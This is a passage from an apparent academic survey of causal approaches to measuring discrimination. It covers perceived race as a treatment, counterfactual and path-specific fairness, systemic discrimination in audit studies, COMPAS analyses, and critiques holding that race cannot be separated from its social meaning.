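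An analyst who compared applicants with equal interview marks would find an effect of only 4 points. This mistake, called post-treatment bias, comes from holding fixed something the treatment has already affected. An input-level test that held the interview mark fixed would have the same flaw. The problem does not arise with a program that receives a completed form, because the race field does not alter the other fields.

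The rule works well only if people are willing to excuse the decision-maker for everything that happened before the decision-maker first perceived a person's race or sex. Greiner thinks people generally are willing to do this in hiring, where the law does not usually hold an employer responsible for discrimination that left some applicants with less education. His counterexample is a university that spends less on women's sports teams because its female students are less interested in sport. Earlier stereotyping probably shaped their interests, and we may want the university to counteract it. In that case, the analyst cannot hold the students' interests fixed.

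The bank's past decisions could raise a similar problem. If the bank had refused the applicant a mortgage in a better neighbourhood ten years earlier because of her race, her present address would predate this interview but come after the bank first perceived her race.

### Objections to replacing race with perception

Marcellesi reasonably asks why only race should receive this treatment, since employers also act on their perceptions of education and experience. An analyst can answer by giving those features two variables as well, as Janzing and colleagues do for every input to a program.

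He also asks whose perception explains a wage gap across many employers. Weinberger makes a similar complaint about hiring committees, noting that researchers can detect discrimination in callbacks without knowing how many people read each résumé or when each of them noticed the applicant's race. This causes little trouble in an experiment, because changing the name before anyone reads the résumé changes what every reader sees. It is a bigger obstacle in studies of existing records, where different people may have formed their perceptions at different times.

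Marcellesi's most serious objection concerns what causes an employer to perceive someone's race. If race is not a cause, it can't cause that perception. Suppose skin colour causes it instead, and skin colour and race do not match perfectly. An employer who pays people less because of their skin colour will then underpay some people outside the racial group and spare some people inside it. Marcellesi doubts that this is racial discrimination.

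Weinberger points out that a current employer's perception cannot explain why a candidate lacks qualifications that earlier discrimination denied her. A model that includes her qualifications therefore needs race as well as the perception. This objection and Marcellesi's count against replacing A with R, but not against using both variables, with an arrow from A to R. The analyst can then estimate the effect of R without first settling what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, raise a more radical objection, that perceiving race is often inseparable from perceiving other features relevant to the decision.

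### Prosecutors who read police reports

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) applies the timing rule to prosecutors in a large American county. After an arrest, a prosecutor reads the police officer's report and decides whether to bring charges. Gaebler and colleagues wanted to know whether the prosecutor's perception of the arrested person's race or gender affected that decision.

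Race may already have affected who was arrested. If officers arrest Black people on weaker grounds than white people, the two groups of arrested people will differ before any prosecutor reviews a case. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo warned in 2020 that researchers using police records could therefore reach wrong conclusions unless implausible assumptions held, such as that officers did not discriminate when making arrests.

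Gaebler and colleagues reply that the officer and the prosecutor perceive the suspect's race at different times. An arrest comes after the officer's perception but before the prosecutor's, so it may be an effect of the officer's perception but is background to the prosecutor's decision. The same is true of the police report, even if the officer slanted it.

Let M = 1 mean that the police arrested someone, and let Y = 1 mean that the prosecutor charged them. R is now the race the prosecutor perceives. The quantity of interest is

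$$E[\,Y(\text{Black}) - Y(\text{white}) \mid M = 1\,]$$

Y(Black) is the decision the prosecutor would make if the report described the person as Black, and Y(white) is the decision if it described the same person as white. Researchers could measure the difference in an experiment by changing the race stated in otherwise identical reports.

To estimate it from existing records, Gaebler and colleagues need an assumption that they call subset ignorability. With C for the recorded features of the case, they assume that

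$$Y(r) \perp R \mid C,\; M = 1$$

for both values of r. In words, among arrested people with the same recorded features, the person's perceived race carries no information about how the prosecutor would decide under either description. The assumption would fail if, for instance, prosecutors read witness statements that the analyst lacked, and such statements were more common in white people's files. Positivity, which Gaebler and colleagues call overlap, must also hold, so every combination of features needs people of both races. The difference then equals

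$$\sum_c P(C = c \mid M = 1)\,\big(E[Y \mid R = \text{Black}, C = c, M = 1] - E[Y \mid R = \text{white}, C = c, M = 1]\big)$$

The analyst compares charging rates within each type of case and averages the differences, weighting each type by how common it is among arrested people.

Gaebler and colleagues first checked the method on simulated arrests in an invented county. Black people there were less likely than white people to be dealing drugs when an officer saw them, but officers were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person who behaved the same way. Prosecutors were also biased, and based their decisions on race, criminal record and the officer's report.

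When the analyst had all three pieces of information, the estimates matched the prosecutors' true bias, however much the officers had discriminated. Without the reports, the analyst always underestimated that bias, because the cases against arrested Black people were weaker on average, which partly hid the prosecutors' greater readiness to charge them.

The real records covered felony arrests between 2013 and 2019. They included criminal history, the alleged offences, the time and place, and whether a weapon, an elderly victim or a gang was involved.

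| | Race | Gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrests | 14,686 Black, 11,232 white | 29,283 male, 5,588 female |
| Share charged | 51% Black, 50% white | 51% male, 45% female |
| Estimated effect of perception | −0.8 points for Black suspects | +2.5 points for male suspects |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to 0.2 | 1.4 to 3.7 |

Prosecutors thus charged Black suspects about as often as white suspects in similar cases, and men slightly more often than similar women. The records did not contain everything prosecutors knew, such as forensic evidence, so subset ignorability probably does not hold exactly. Gaebler and colleagues calculated how far a missing factor could shift the estimates. A factor with as much explanatory power as criminal history would not reverse the sign of either estimate. One with as much as the alleged offences could reverse the sign for race, although that means little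 when the estimate is so close to zero. In the most extreme case they considered, the missing factor had as much explanatory power as everything in the records except the alleged offences, and the effect of race could exceed 13 points.

The study also did not measure the race that prosecutors perceived. It used the race in the records, except that Gaebler and colleagues identified Hispanic people by surname because the records apparently listed them as white. Other studies of prosecutors have had mixed results. According to Gaebler and colleagues, an experiment that varied the suspect's race in invented cases found no bias. But Rehavi and Starr, who followed nearly 40,000 people through the federal system, found that prosecutors' decisions to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences were a major source of the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants.

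An estimate of discrimination by prosecutors excludes discrimination by the police. To include it, an analyst has to change the officer's perception before the arrest. Records of arrested people are not enough, because they omit everyone the officer let go. The analyst could go back further, to the decision to stop someone or to patrol the neighbourhood. Gaebler and colleagues observe that even birth is not a natural starting point, because the race of the person's parents may have mattered earlier.

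The starting point of the analysis can greatly affect how fair the system appears. In 1,637 drug-possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white suspects at nearly identical rates. Yet 62 per cent of the people they charged were Black, far more than the Black share of the county's residents.

### Race in Brazilian employment records

American prosecutors will usually perceive the same race as the arresting officer did, so it rarely matters whose perception an analyst uses, but in Brazil it often does. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* (Sant’Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer, 2026) compares three measures of race for about 330,000 workers.

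The first measure comes from employers, who must report every formal employee's race to the government each year. They receive no guidance on how, and most seem to rely on their own judgement instead of asking the worker. Sant'Anna and colleagues took the workers' own view from the electoral register, where candidates for political office declare their race. Most candidates seek part-time posts on local councils and keep ordinary jobs.

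The register also contains standardized photographs, from which the researchers measured skin tone. Their software isolated the skin in each photograph, sorted its pixels into five groups by colour, discarded the two smallest groups because they were often shadows, and averaged the rest. The employment records cover 2003 to 2015, and all the workers ran for office at least once between 2014 and 2024.

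Sant'Anna and colleagues grouped the official racial categories as white and non-white. The employer's classification differed from the worker's own in 28 per cent of the yearly records. Employers recorded about 40 per cent of self-declared non-white workers as white, and about 18 per cent of self-declared white workers as non-white. Recorded race also changed for 23 per cent of workers who changed jobs.

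Careless form-filling is unlikely to explain most of the disagreements, because they were concentrated among people with intermediate skin tones and employers almost never recorded a different gender from the one the worker declared. However, self-declared race can also change. Among people who ran for office more than once, 16 per cent of declarations switched between white and non-white from one election to the next.

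Employers' classifications also depended on education. Among workers with the same skin tone, those with a university degree were 10 percentage points more likely to be recorded as white than those who had not finished high school. The pattern persisted among workers who declared the same race and among workers in the same occupation at the same firm. These comparisons are observational, so other differences that accompany a degree, such as speech or dress, may explain part of the gap.

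If education affects the employer's perception, the graph of the loan case needs another arrow, from X to R. Education still precedes the perception, so an analyst can hold it fixed under the timing rule. But doing so removes some of the variation in perceived race that the analyst needs. In the extreme case, an employer might classify everyone with a degree as white and everyone else as non-white. Workers with the same education would then never differ in perceived race, and overlap would fail. If the employer occasionally recorded a worker's race wrongly at random, the analyst could still compare equally educated workers whose recorded race differed, but would find no wage gap between them, even if the employer paid less to everyone they saw as non-white.

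Sant’Anna and colleagues therefore estimated wage gaps in two ways. The conventional method compares workers whom employers recorded as white with those they recorded as non-white. The alternative starts from skin tone. Workers whose skin was one standard deviation darker earned 2.6 per cent less, and employers were 11 percentage points more likely to record them as non-white. Dividing one figure by the other scales the wage difference up to a full change of category:

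$$\frac{\text{wage penalty}}{\text{rise in probability of being recorded as non-white}} = \frac{0.026}{0.11} \approx 0.24$$

The exact figure is 23.5 per cent.

| Wage penalty for non-white workers | No controls | Same demographics, firm and occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By employer-recorded race | 14.8% | 2.1% |
| By skin tone, scaled to recorded race | 23.5% | 8.0% |

Controlling for differences in workers and jobs reduces the conventional gap by almost 90 per cent, but the scaled gap by only about 65 per cent. The controls shrink the wage penalty for darker skin by about 80 per cent, but they also weaken the link between skin tone and recorded race by about 40 per cent. Sant'Anna and colleagues conclude that the conventional method overstates how much of the gap is explained by differences in productivity.

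The 8.0 per cent figure is the causal effect of being seen as non-white only if skin tone affects wages solely through the race the employer assigns to the worker. This may be false. For example, employers might prefer lighter skin among workers they regard as non-white, and similar-looking workers may still differ in productivity. Even if the condition holds, the figure applies only to workers whose perceived race depends on their skin tone. Errors in the employment records can also shrink the conventional estimate, so the difference between 2.1 and 8.0 per cent does not come entirely from how employers perceive race. Political candidates are also not typical workers, since they are more often male and the racial wage gap among them is smaller than in the rest of the workforce.

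### The person mistaken for someone else

The disagreements in Brazil raise the question of how to analyze cases where A and R differ. Suppose an employer wrongly believes that a white candidate is Black and rejects them for that reason. Greiner and Rubin define the treatment as the employer's belief, so the mistake makes no difference to the effect they would measure.

Weinberger considers a view on which mistreating someone because of a mistaken belief about their race is not racial discrimination, because the victim must actually belong to the race in question, as their society understands it. He admits that this consequence may be controversial. He builds accuracy into the model because, he argues, racial discrimination as a social phenomenon depends on people recognizing one another's race fairly reliably. He does not deny that people suffer from mistaken classifications, but regards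 these cases as aberrant and not the main concern of research or legal protection. He compares them to the case of an imaginary student whose classmates tease her about a birthmark she does not have, which someone studying how real birthmarks lead to distress can ignore.

Ignoring rare mistakes may be reasonable in a study of a whole society, but it does not help the rejected candidate, who lost the job for the same reason a Black candidate would have. This approach is also hard to apply in Brazil, where mismatches are common. When one employer records a worker as white and the next records them as non-white, it may be unclear which employer is mistaken.

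Whether someone can claim discrimination based on a mistaken belief about their race can depend on the wording of the law. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment "because of a protected characteristic" and does not require the victim to have that characteristic, so a person whom an employer wrongly believes to be Black can bring a claim. In the United States, Title VII forbids discrimination "because of such individual's race". Some federal judges have concluded from the words "such individual's" that the victim must belong to the group, while others have allowed claims based on a mistaken belief. American disability law expressly protects people whom an employer regards as having an impairment.

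### Leaving race as it is

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, keep race and everyone's perception of it fixed and ask what else would have had to be different for the person to receive a different decision. This avoids the manipulability objection.

Backtracking counterfactuals leave every equation in the causal model unchanged. Kusner and colleagues replace the equation for A, but a backtracking analyst keeps both that equation and the person's actual value of A, and considers alternative background factors, U*. The analyst must specify which alternatives are possible for this person and how much weight to give each. The alternatives that lead to the other decision show what would have had to be different.

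Bynum and colleagues illustrate this with an employer who hires every majority applicant but hires minority applicants only if their qualification score is above zero. Assume that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that any applicant could have had any score. In the alternatives where a minority applicant gets the job, her score is always above zero and averages about 0.8. A majority applicant gets the job whatever his score, so his score averages 0.

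The employer therefore violates a standard that Bynum and colleagues call group-level equality of counterfactual opportunity. In this example it requires that

$$P(X^* \mid \hat{Y}^* = y^*, A = 0) = P(X^* \mid \hat{Y}^* = y^*, A = 1)$$

for both decisions y*. X* is the qualification score in the imagined alternatives, Ŷ* is the decision there, and A = 1 stands for the majority group. A related measure compares the effort that people would need to make. A minority applicant with a score of −1 would have to raise it by more than one point to get the job, while a majority applicant with the same score would not have to raise it at all.

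This calculation compares what a rejected applicant would have needed to get the job with what other people would have needed. It shows the employer's preference without anyone having to imagine a person of another race. But it does not directly show whether she would have got the job if the employer had seen her as white.

The analyst must also decide which characteristics count as part of a person's opportunity. Bynum and colleagues applied a version of their standard for individuals to data on American law students, which Kusner and colleagues had used to illustrate counterfactual fairness. They tested four predictors of whether a student's first-year grades would be high or low, including one that was counterfactually fair in Kusner and colleagues' sense and one that guessed at random. All four failed the standard when law school admission test scores were counted as part of a student's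 opportunity.

Even random guessing fails because it doesn't change the existing difference in scores between the groups. In simulated hiring data with a similar imbalance between age groups, Bynum and colleagues found that a predictor could easily pass if the analyst considered the imbalance morally acceptable and left the unequal qualification out of the comparison. If the analyst considers the imbalance unfair, they argue that the remedy is to change the process that caused it.

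## The case for counting a different address or job

The race-blind rule in the loan example passes an input-level test, which holds the applicant's job and address fixed, but it scores her 11 points lower than it would have if she had been in group 0. If people in group 1 have worse jobs and neighbourhoods because earlier employers and landlords turned them away, the bank adds to those losses by refusing her a loan, even if it neither knows nor intends this.

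*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives the real example of the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required employees to have a high-school diploma to transfer to other jobs within it. Black and white employees with the same schooling had the same chance of a transfer, so changing the race on an employee's file would have made no difference. But the rule excluded Black employees who could do the work but lacked a diploma partly because of discrimination in secondary schools. The Court found the policy discriminatory, noting that a diploma had no bearing on ability to do the jobs.

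Kusner and colleagues argue that ignoring race can make a fair system unfair. In their example, aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and have more accidents. Drivers of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge careful drivers of that race. If it also knows each driver's race, it can allow for the difference in taste and use colour only as a sign of aggressive driving.

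The records a program learns from can also reflect past injustice. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that uses arrest records to decide where to send police. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, and a resident with no arrest record may simply not have been caught. A program could predict arrests accurately and still reproduce the old policing pattern.

### Predicting from what race did not affect

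Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of A, which are variables that can't be reached by following arrows from A. Changing A doesn't change these variables, so it doesn't change a prediction calculated from them.

In the loan example, the job grade J and neighbourhood rating Z are descendants of A, but the background factors U_J and U_Z are not. If the equations are right, the bank can work out the background factors from the form as J + R and Z + 2R, and base the score on them:

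$$S = 37 + 5U_J + 3U_Z = 37 + 5J + 3Z + 11R$$

The applicant now scores 69, as she would have in group 0. The rule fails an input-level test, because changing R alone takes 11 points off her score. It could also expose the bank to a disparate treatment claim, since two applicants with the same job and address would get different scores because of race.

The argument for the extra points is that the same job grade is a greater achievement for someone who faced more obstacles. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic doubted that counterfactual fairness captures this. They imagined a law-school applicant whose disability halves the time she can study, and objected that the definition would treat her as average. Silva, who helped write the original definition, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Silva compares her with an applicant who has the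 same grades and no disability. If the disability never improves anyone's grades, she would have done at least as well without it, and the other applicant would have done no better with it. A fair predictor that rewards both the grades a person would get with the disability and the grades they would get without it therefore ranks her at least as high as the other applicant.

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average from undergraduate grades and the law school admission test score. They assumed that race and sex affect all three measures, so a fair predictor could not use any observed variable directly. They therefore inferred unobserved variables in two ways.

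The first method assumes that each student has a level of knowledge, unaffected by race or sex, that influences all three results. Kusner and colleagues estimated it for each student and predicted the first-year average from the estimate. The second method does not say what the background factors are. For college grades it uses the equation

$$\text{grades} = b + w_1\,\text{race} + w_2\,\text{sex} + \varepsilon$$

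where ε is the part of a student's grades that race and sex do not account for. A similar equation gives the corresponding part of the test score, and the predictor uses only these two remainders.

| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Grades, test score, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades, test score | 0.894 |
| Fair, second method | Remainders of grades and test score | 0.918 |
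| Fair, first method | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' root mean squared errors are 5 to 6 per cent larger than the full predictor's. The method is meant to lose some accuracy, because if race affects first-year averages unfairly, a predictor that matched them perfectly would be unfair too.

Kusner and colleagues then used the knowledge model to simulate students with their actual race and sex and with these changed. Changing race shifted the predictions of both the full and unaware predictors, though the unaware one came closer to fairness. Changing sex made little difference because sex had only a weak effect on grades and test scores in the fitted model.

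If the knowledge model is correct, this experiment shows that leaving race out of a predictor does not make it counterfactually fair. The experiment can't show that the model is correct, because the simulated students were generated from that model. If worse schools had reduced some students' knowledge because of their race, that harm would carry over into the knowledge-based predictions, and the simulation would not reveal it.

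### One route at a time

Kusner and colleagues' definition counts every route from the attribute A to the decision. The definition in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) counts only a set of routes, Π, that the analyst chooses. The analyst changes A along the routes in Π, keeps its actual value along all the others, and checks whether the decision changes. If Π contains every route, this definition is the same as counterfactual fairness.

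In the loan example, let f be the bank's scoring rule, and let J_a and Z_a be the job grade and neighbourhood rating that the applicant has as a member of her actual group, a. Z_a′ is the neighbourhood rating she would have had in the other group. The effect of race through her address is

$$f(a, J_a, Z_{a'}) - f(a, J_a, Z_a)$$

and the effect through the race field is

$$f(a', J_a, Z_a) - f(a, J_a, Z_a)$$

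The second formula describes an input-level test, since J_a and Z_a are already on her form. The test measures only the effect along the route A → R → Ŷ, which accounts for 4 of the 15 points under the bank's original rule. The first formula contains Z_a′, which nobody has observed, so the analyst needs an equation for how race affects where people live.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along routes that are not allowed. In their example, an agency hires construction workers. Gender should not affect its decisions directly, or through the number of children an applicant has. But gender may affect the result of a strength test, and the agency can reasonably use that result because the work is physically demanding. The same test would be hard to justify for accountants.

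Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, take a similar view of graduate admissions at Berkeley, a well-known case of alleged sex bias. Women were rejected more often than men because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates, and Chiappa and Gillam do not consider this effect of gender unfair. Counterfactual fairness in its original form doesn't allow that exception. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if no hidden factor affects more than one of the variables in the example, a counterfactually fair process must admit men and women at the same overall rate. Under that condition, Berkeley would fail the test even if every department treated men and women identically.

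The choice of routes determines which job and address the bank should treat as the loan applicant's. The table shows her score under the race-blind rule, where the pass mark is 60.

| Routes considered unfair | Job grade used | Neighbourhood rating used | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 3 | 2 | 58 |
| Through the job | 4 | 2 | 63 |
| Through the neighbourhood | 3 | 4 | 64 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 69 |

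Chiappa and Gillam's method replaces a rating of 2 with the 4 she would have had. It uses Kusner and colleagues' steps of abduction, action and prediction, but changes the attribute only along the unfair routes. This keeps the other information about the person in the affected variables, so an applicant from group 1 who lives in an unusually good neighbourhood still gets credit for it.

Nabi and Shpitser's method discards more. They fit a predictive model as closely as possible to the data while keeping the unfair effect within a narrow range. In census data on income, they treated gender's direct effect and its effect through marital status as unfair. Under an ordinary model, a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if gender acted on those routes as it does for a man. Constraining this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced the model's accuracy from 82 to 72 per cent.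 Much of the loss probably occurred because the constrained model averaged over each person's marital status, education and work instead of using the actual values. Leaving gender out kept the accuracy at 82 per cent but did not remove the effect.

### When one employer's bias affects the next

Economists usually measure direct discrimination, which is Bohren, Hull and Imas's term for the effect of a person's group on a decision when everything else the decision-maker sees stays the same. In a later version of their paper (2024), they define systemic discrimination as the disparity that arises because direct discrimination in other decisions has changed the person's relevant characteristics. Total discrimination is direct and systemic discrimination together.

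Researchers choose which other decisions to include. Bohren and colleagues separate out differences that arise outside those decisions, such as innate differences in physical capacity. Total discrimination can therefore be smaller than the full effect of A in Kusner and colleagues' definition. But it is much easier to study, because researchers can vary the name on an application at each stage without having to work out how the applicant's life would have differed if they had been born into another group.

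Bohren and colleagues sent fictitious job applications to automotive firms to measure how discrimination accumulates. An earlier study had found especially large racial gaps in callbacks at these firms. In the first round, when no applicant had work experience, applicants with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points, or 90 per cent, more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names.

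In the second round, some applicants had held one similar job. Experience raised the callback rate by 10 points overall, and the racial gap among experienced applicants was only 4 points. An ordinary audit study of experienced applicants would have measured only the smaller gap. But if Black applicants get fewer first jobs, fewer of them will have the experience that second employers reward.

Bohren and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by counting local job openings and asking hiring managers how often callbacks lead to jobs. They found that about half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic, so measuring only direct discrimination would have missed that half. The figure is partly calculated, because the applicants were invented and never held a first job, and it comes from firms chosen for their high levels of discrimination. The systemic part was largest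 where the number of openings was moderate. This makes sense because few people of either race gain experience where jobs are very scarce, and most people eventually do where jobs are plentiful.

Their second experiment concerned recommendation letters. Bohren and colleagues gave invented résumés male or female names and had a language model write a letter for each. The letters for men and women differed noticeably in their wording. Real hiring managers then rated three sets of applications:

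| Set | Name | Letter written for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Male | A man |
| B | Female | A man |
| C | Female | A woman |

Comparing A with B isolates direct discrimination by the managers, and comparing B with C isolates the effect of the letters. The managers assigned set A wages 21 per cent higher than those of set C and were substantially more likely to hire from it. The gaps between A and B, which differed only in the name, were too small to distinguish from chance. The name was the input that represented gender to the letter writer, but for the managers the letter was a downstream variable. An experiment that changed the name and kept the letter would have suggested that women faced no disadvantage.

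Employers may not correct for the effects of earlier discrimination even when they know about them. In the 2022 version of the paper, Bohren and colleagues told hiring managers how earlier discrimination had reduced Black applicants' work experience. The managers still gave lower ratings to applicants with the reduced experience, and direct discrimination was small.

### What the data leave open

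An attribute-level test needs equations for how a person's life would have differed if their protected attribute had been different. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations are generally impossible to falsify, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

An analyst could avoid the problem if counterfactual fairness amounted to equal approval rates, which anyone can check from records. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that it nearly does. They argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, meaning that its results have the same distribution in each group, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair.

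Silva accepts the first claim only for simple graphs, such as one in which no common cause links the attribute to the other variables, and rejects the second. His counterexample is a rule that judges people by how far their test score X is from their own group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

If scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the rule's results have the same distribution in both groups. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the score a person would get in one group and the score the same person would get in the other. For someone who is s standard deviations above average in their actual group, the result in the other group would follow a normal distribution with

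$$\text{mean} = \rho s, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - \rho^2$$

The rule passes if ρ is 1, because the person would be just as far above average in the other group, and fails if ρ is 0, because the person's actual score doesn't help predict their score in the other group. No data can determine ρ, because nobody has a score in both groups. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would produce only one score for each person.

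The loan example avoids this difficulty by assuming that membership of group 1 lowers everyone's job grade by exactly one. The average grades would be the same if half the group lost two grades and the other half lost none. Under the race-blind rule, our applicant's score in group 0 would then be 74 or 64 instead of 69, depending on which half she belonged to.

*Simulating counterfactuals* recommends testing a predictor under several reasonable causal models and treating failure under any of them as a sign that the predictor is not fair in general. The advice is sensible, but a predictor that passes under every model tried might still fail under another.

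### How wide the answers can be

COMPAS is a program used in American courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so outside researchers can't change an input and rerun the program. They have instead studied scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organization ProPublica published in 2016.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculated a range for each effect instead of a single value. They used an algorithm to infer which causal graphs could have produced the data, and ruled out arrows that made no sense, such as one from a person's criminal record to their race. Then they sampled thousands of models that fitted the remaining graph and the data, calculated the effect in each, and reported the range that contained the middle 95 per cent of the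 results.

One of their questions was how a woman's chance of a high score (above 5 out of 10) would have changed if she had been a man.

| Woman's charge and record | Lower end | Upper end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misdemeanour, at most two prior offences | +7.9 points | +47.4 points |
| Felony, at most two prior offences | −6.3 points | +31.0 points |
| Misdemeanour, more than two prior offences | −35.6 points | +6.6 points |
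| Felony, more than two prior offences | −40.8 points | −2.0 points |

In two of the four cases, the range doesn't show whether being a man would have raised or lowered her chance. In the other two, it shows the direction, but the effect could be small or very large.

The inferred graph had no causal path from race to the score, so changing race had exactly zero effect on the score, and COMPAS automatically satisfied Kusner and colleagues' definition. Yet African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. Rho and colleagues attribute this gap to unmeasured factors associated with both race and the score, which they estimate contribute 23.5 to 27.7 points. They suggest that zip code might be one such factor, and argue that the gap should still count as unfair because the program might infer a defendant's zip code and use it.

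Nabi and Shpitser had drawn a different graph for the same county's data, with one arrow from race to prior convictions and another directly from race to the outcome. They treated the effect through convictions as fair. They estimated that, through the remaining effect alone, a white defendant's odds of being classed as high-risk would have been 2.1 times as high if he had been African-American, and concluded that COMPAS was probably "severely discriminatory".

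The two studies disagree mainly because their graphs differ. It is hard to believe that race has no effect on the score, even through policing and criminal records, and Rho and colleagues warn that their results depend on the graph being correct. But Nabi and Shpitser's "direct" effect is also easy to misread. They say that COMPAS does not use race as an input, so an input-level test of race would find no effect. Their direct arrow therefore covers every route they did not model separately, including routes through other inputs such as family history. Giving R its own variable would have made this clear.

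### When the difference in risk is real

Some downstream differences seem fair to use, as in the earlier example of a visual impairment that affects driving. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* therefore proposes a weaker standard, under which an attribute may affect a prediction by no more than it affects the outcome itself:

$$\alpha_{\hat{Y}} \le \alpha_Y$$

Here α_Y is how much the attribute changes the probability of the outcome for a particular person, and α_Ŷ is how much it changes the prediction. If an impairment raises someone's risk of an accident by 10 percentage points, the prediction may rise by 10 points but not by 15.

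A path-specific standard can handle this case too, by allowing the route through driving ability. The two approaches differ on loans. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* assumes that ethnicity has no effect on creditworthiness. But if employers have kept group 1's wages low, and people on low wages default more often, belonging to group 1 raises the risk of default, and the weaker standard lets the bank count all the extra risk. Kusner and colleagues reject this because the default itself may result from injustice. For example, a qualified person may miss repayments because a prejudiced employer refused to hire them.

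That reply explains why the extra risk is unfair but doesn't remove it. Silva considers a business owner who is more likely to fail because the local community is prejudiced. If a bank approves a loan based on a counterfactually fair prediction, the owner may end up in debt. Similarly, a university that admits a disadvantaged student may be setting them up to fail if the same disadvantages continue after admission.

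Silva answers that a higher risk of failure does not make failure certain. A lender could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by the fair prediction. He also argues that the applicant should not bear most of the loss from failure. Governments or charities could cover part of it, tax incentives could encourage banks to lend, and universities could make it easy for struggling students to move to a more suitable programme. Without such support, a bank that adopted the fair ranking would absorb the extra defaults, and some of its borrowers would be worse off than if it had turned them down.

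## The case that race cannot be separated from what it is made of

An attribute-level test treats a person's job and address as effects of race. Some critics think that facts such as segregated neighbourhoods and unequal job prospects are instead part of what race is, and that an analyst therefore cannot change race while holding them fixed.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes this argument about police and prosecutors in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, uses make-up to pass as white and find out how New York treats a white man. Holland doubted that anyone could assign a race. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that people can carry out manipulations like Murphy's, but objects that make-up changes only skin colour and that changing the name on a résumé changes only the name. To call the result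 of either change "the effect of race", a researcher has to assume that race is nothing more than the signs by which people recognize it.

She starts from social constructionism about race, the view that racial categories exist through social practices. Many scholars accept this view. In the United States, slavery, colonization, immigration laws and segregated housing made skin colour important. Her argument also depends on a "thick" version of the view, in which such social facts are part of what a person's race is. The thick version does not follow from social constructionism alone, because a practice could create a category and still be a separate cause that affects its members.

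Kohler-Hausmann also argues that nobody can recognize discrimination without a moral view. She defines discrimination as acting on or reproducing some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Suppose an employer fires a pregnant worker and says the reason is the physical accommodations she needs, not her pregnancy. To call this pregnancy discrimination, we have to know what pregnancy involves and have a view about what employers owe pregnant workers.

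*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) describes an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it differs from sex discrimination because earlobes have no social significance. Similarly, Lily Hu's essay *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) points out that researchers compare callbacks for Greg and Jamal, not for Katie and Claire.

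### Changing one part and leaving the others

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann direct their argument at modularity, the assumption that an analyst can set one variable in a causal model without the same act directly changing another. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley. Let A be an applicant's sex, D the department she applies to and Ŷ the decision:

$$D = f_D(A), \qquad \hat{Y} = f_{\hat{Y}}(A, D)$$

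To find the direct effect of sex in the mathematics department, an analyst replaces the equation for D with D = mathematics, as if everyone had to apply there. The analyst then sets A to male and to female in turn, and compares the decisions the second equation gives. This works only if changing D leaves both the second equation and the meaning of A unchanged.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that it would. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate the subject with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call mathematics "a male-y thing" and regard such facts as part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. If everyone applied to mathematics, the association might disappear, and admissions staff might respond to an applicant's sex differently. The second equation describes how staff respond now.

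They compare this to religion. Suppose all Catholics stopped attending Mass on Sunday and went to a Jewish service on Saturday instead. In a modular model, being Catholic would keep its meaning and its other effects. But attending Mass is part of what makes someone Catholic, so changing it for everyone would change the religion.

In the loan example, an analyst might set everyone's neighbourhood rating, Z, to 4 and keep the equation for job grades, J = U_J − A. If living in worse neighbourhoods is part of what it is to belong to group 1, this intervention changes A as well as Z. The analyst has not said what A now means, or why belonging to group 1 should still lower a person's job grade by one.

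Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can be exceptions. A Catholic who has given up Mass may still be a Catholic, and a member of group 1 can live in an expensive neighbourhood. Their claim is about general relations between categories, and they think researchers study individuals to discover those relations. But the loan applicant wants to know about her own case, and race would still have the same meaning in the rest of society if her life alone had gone differently.

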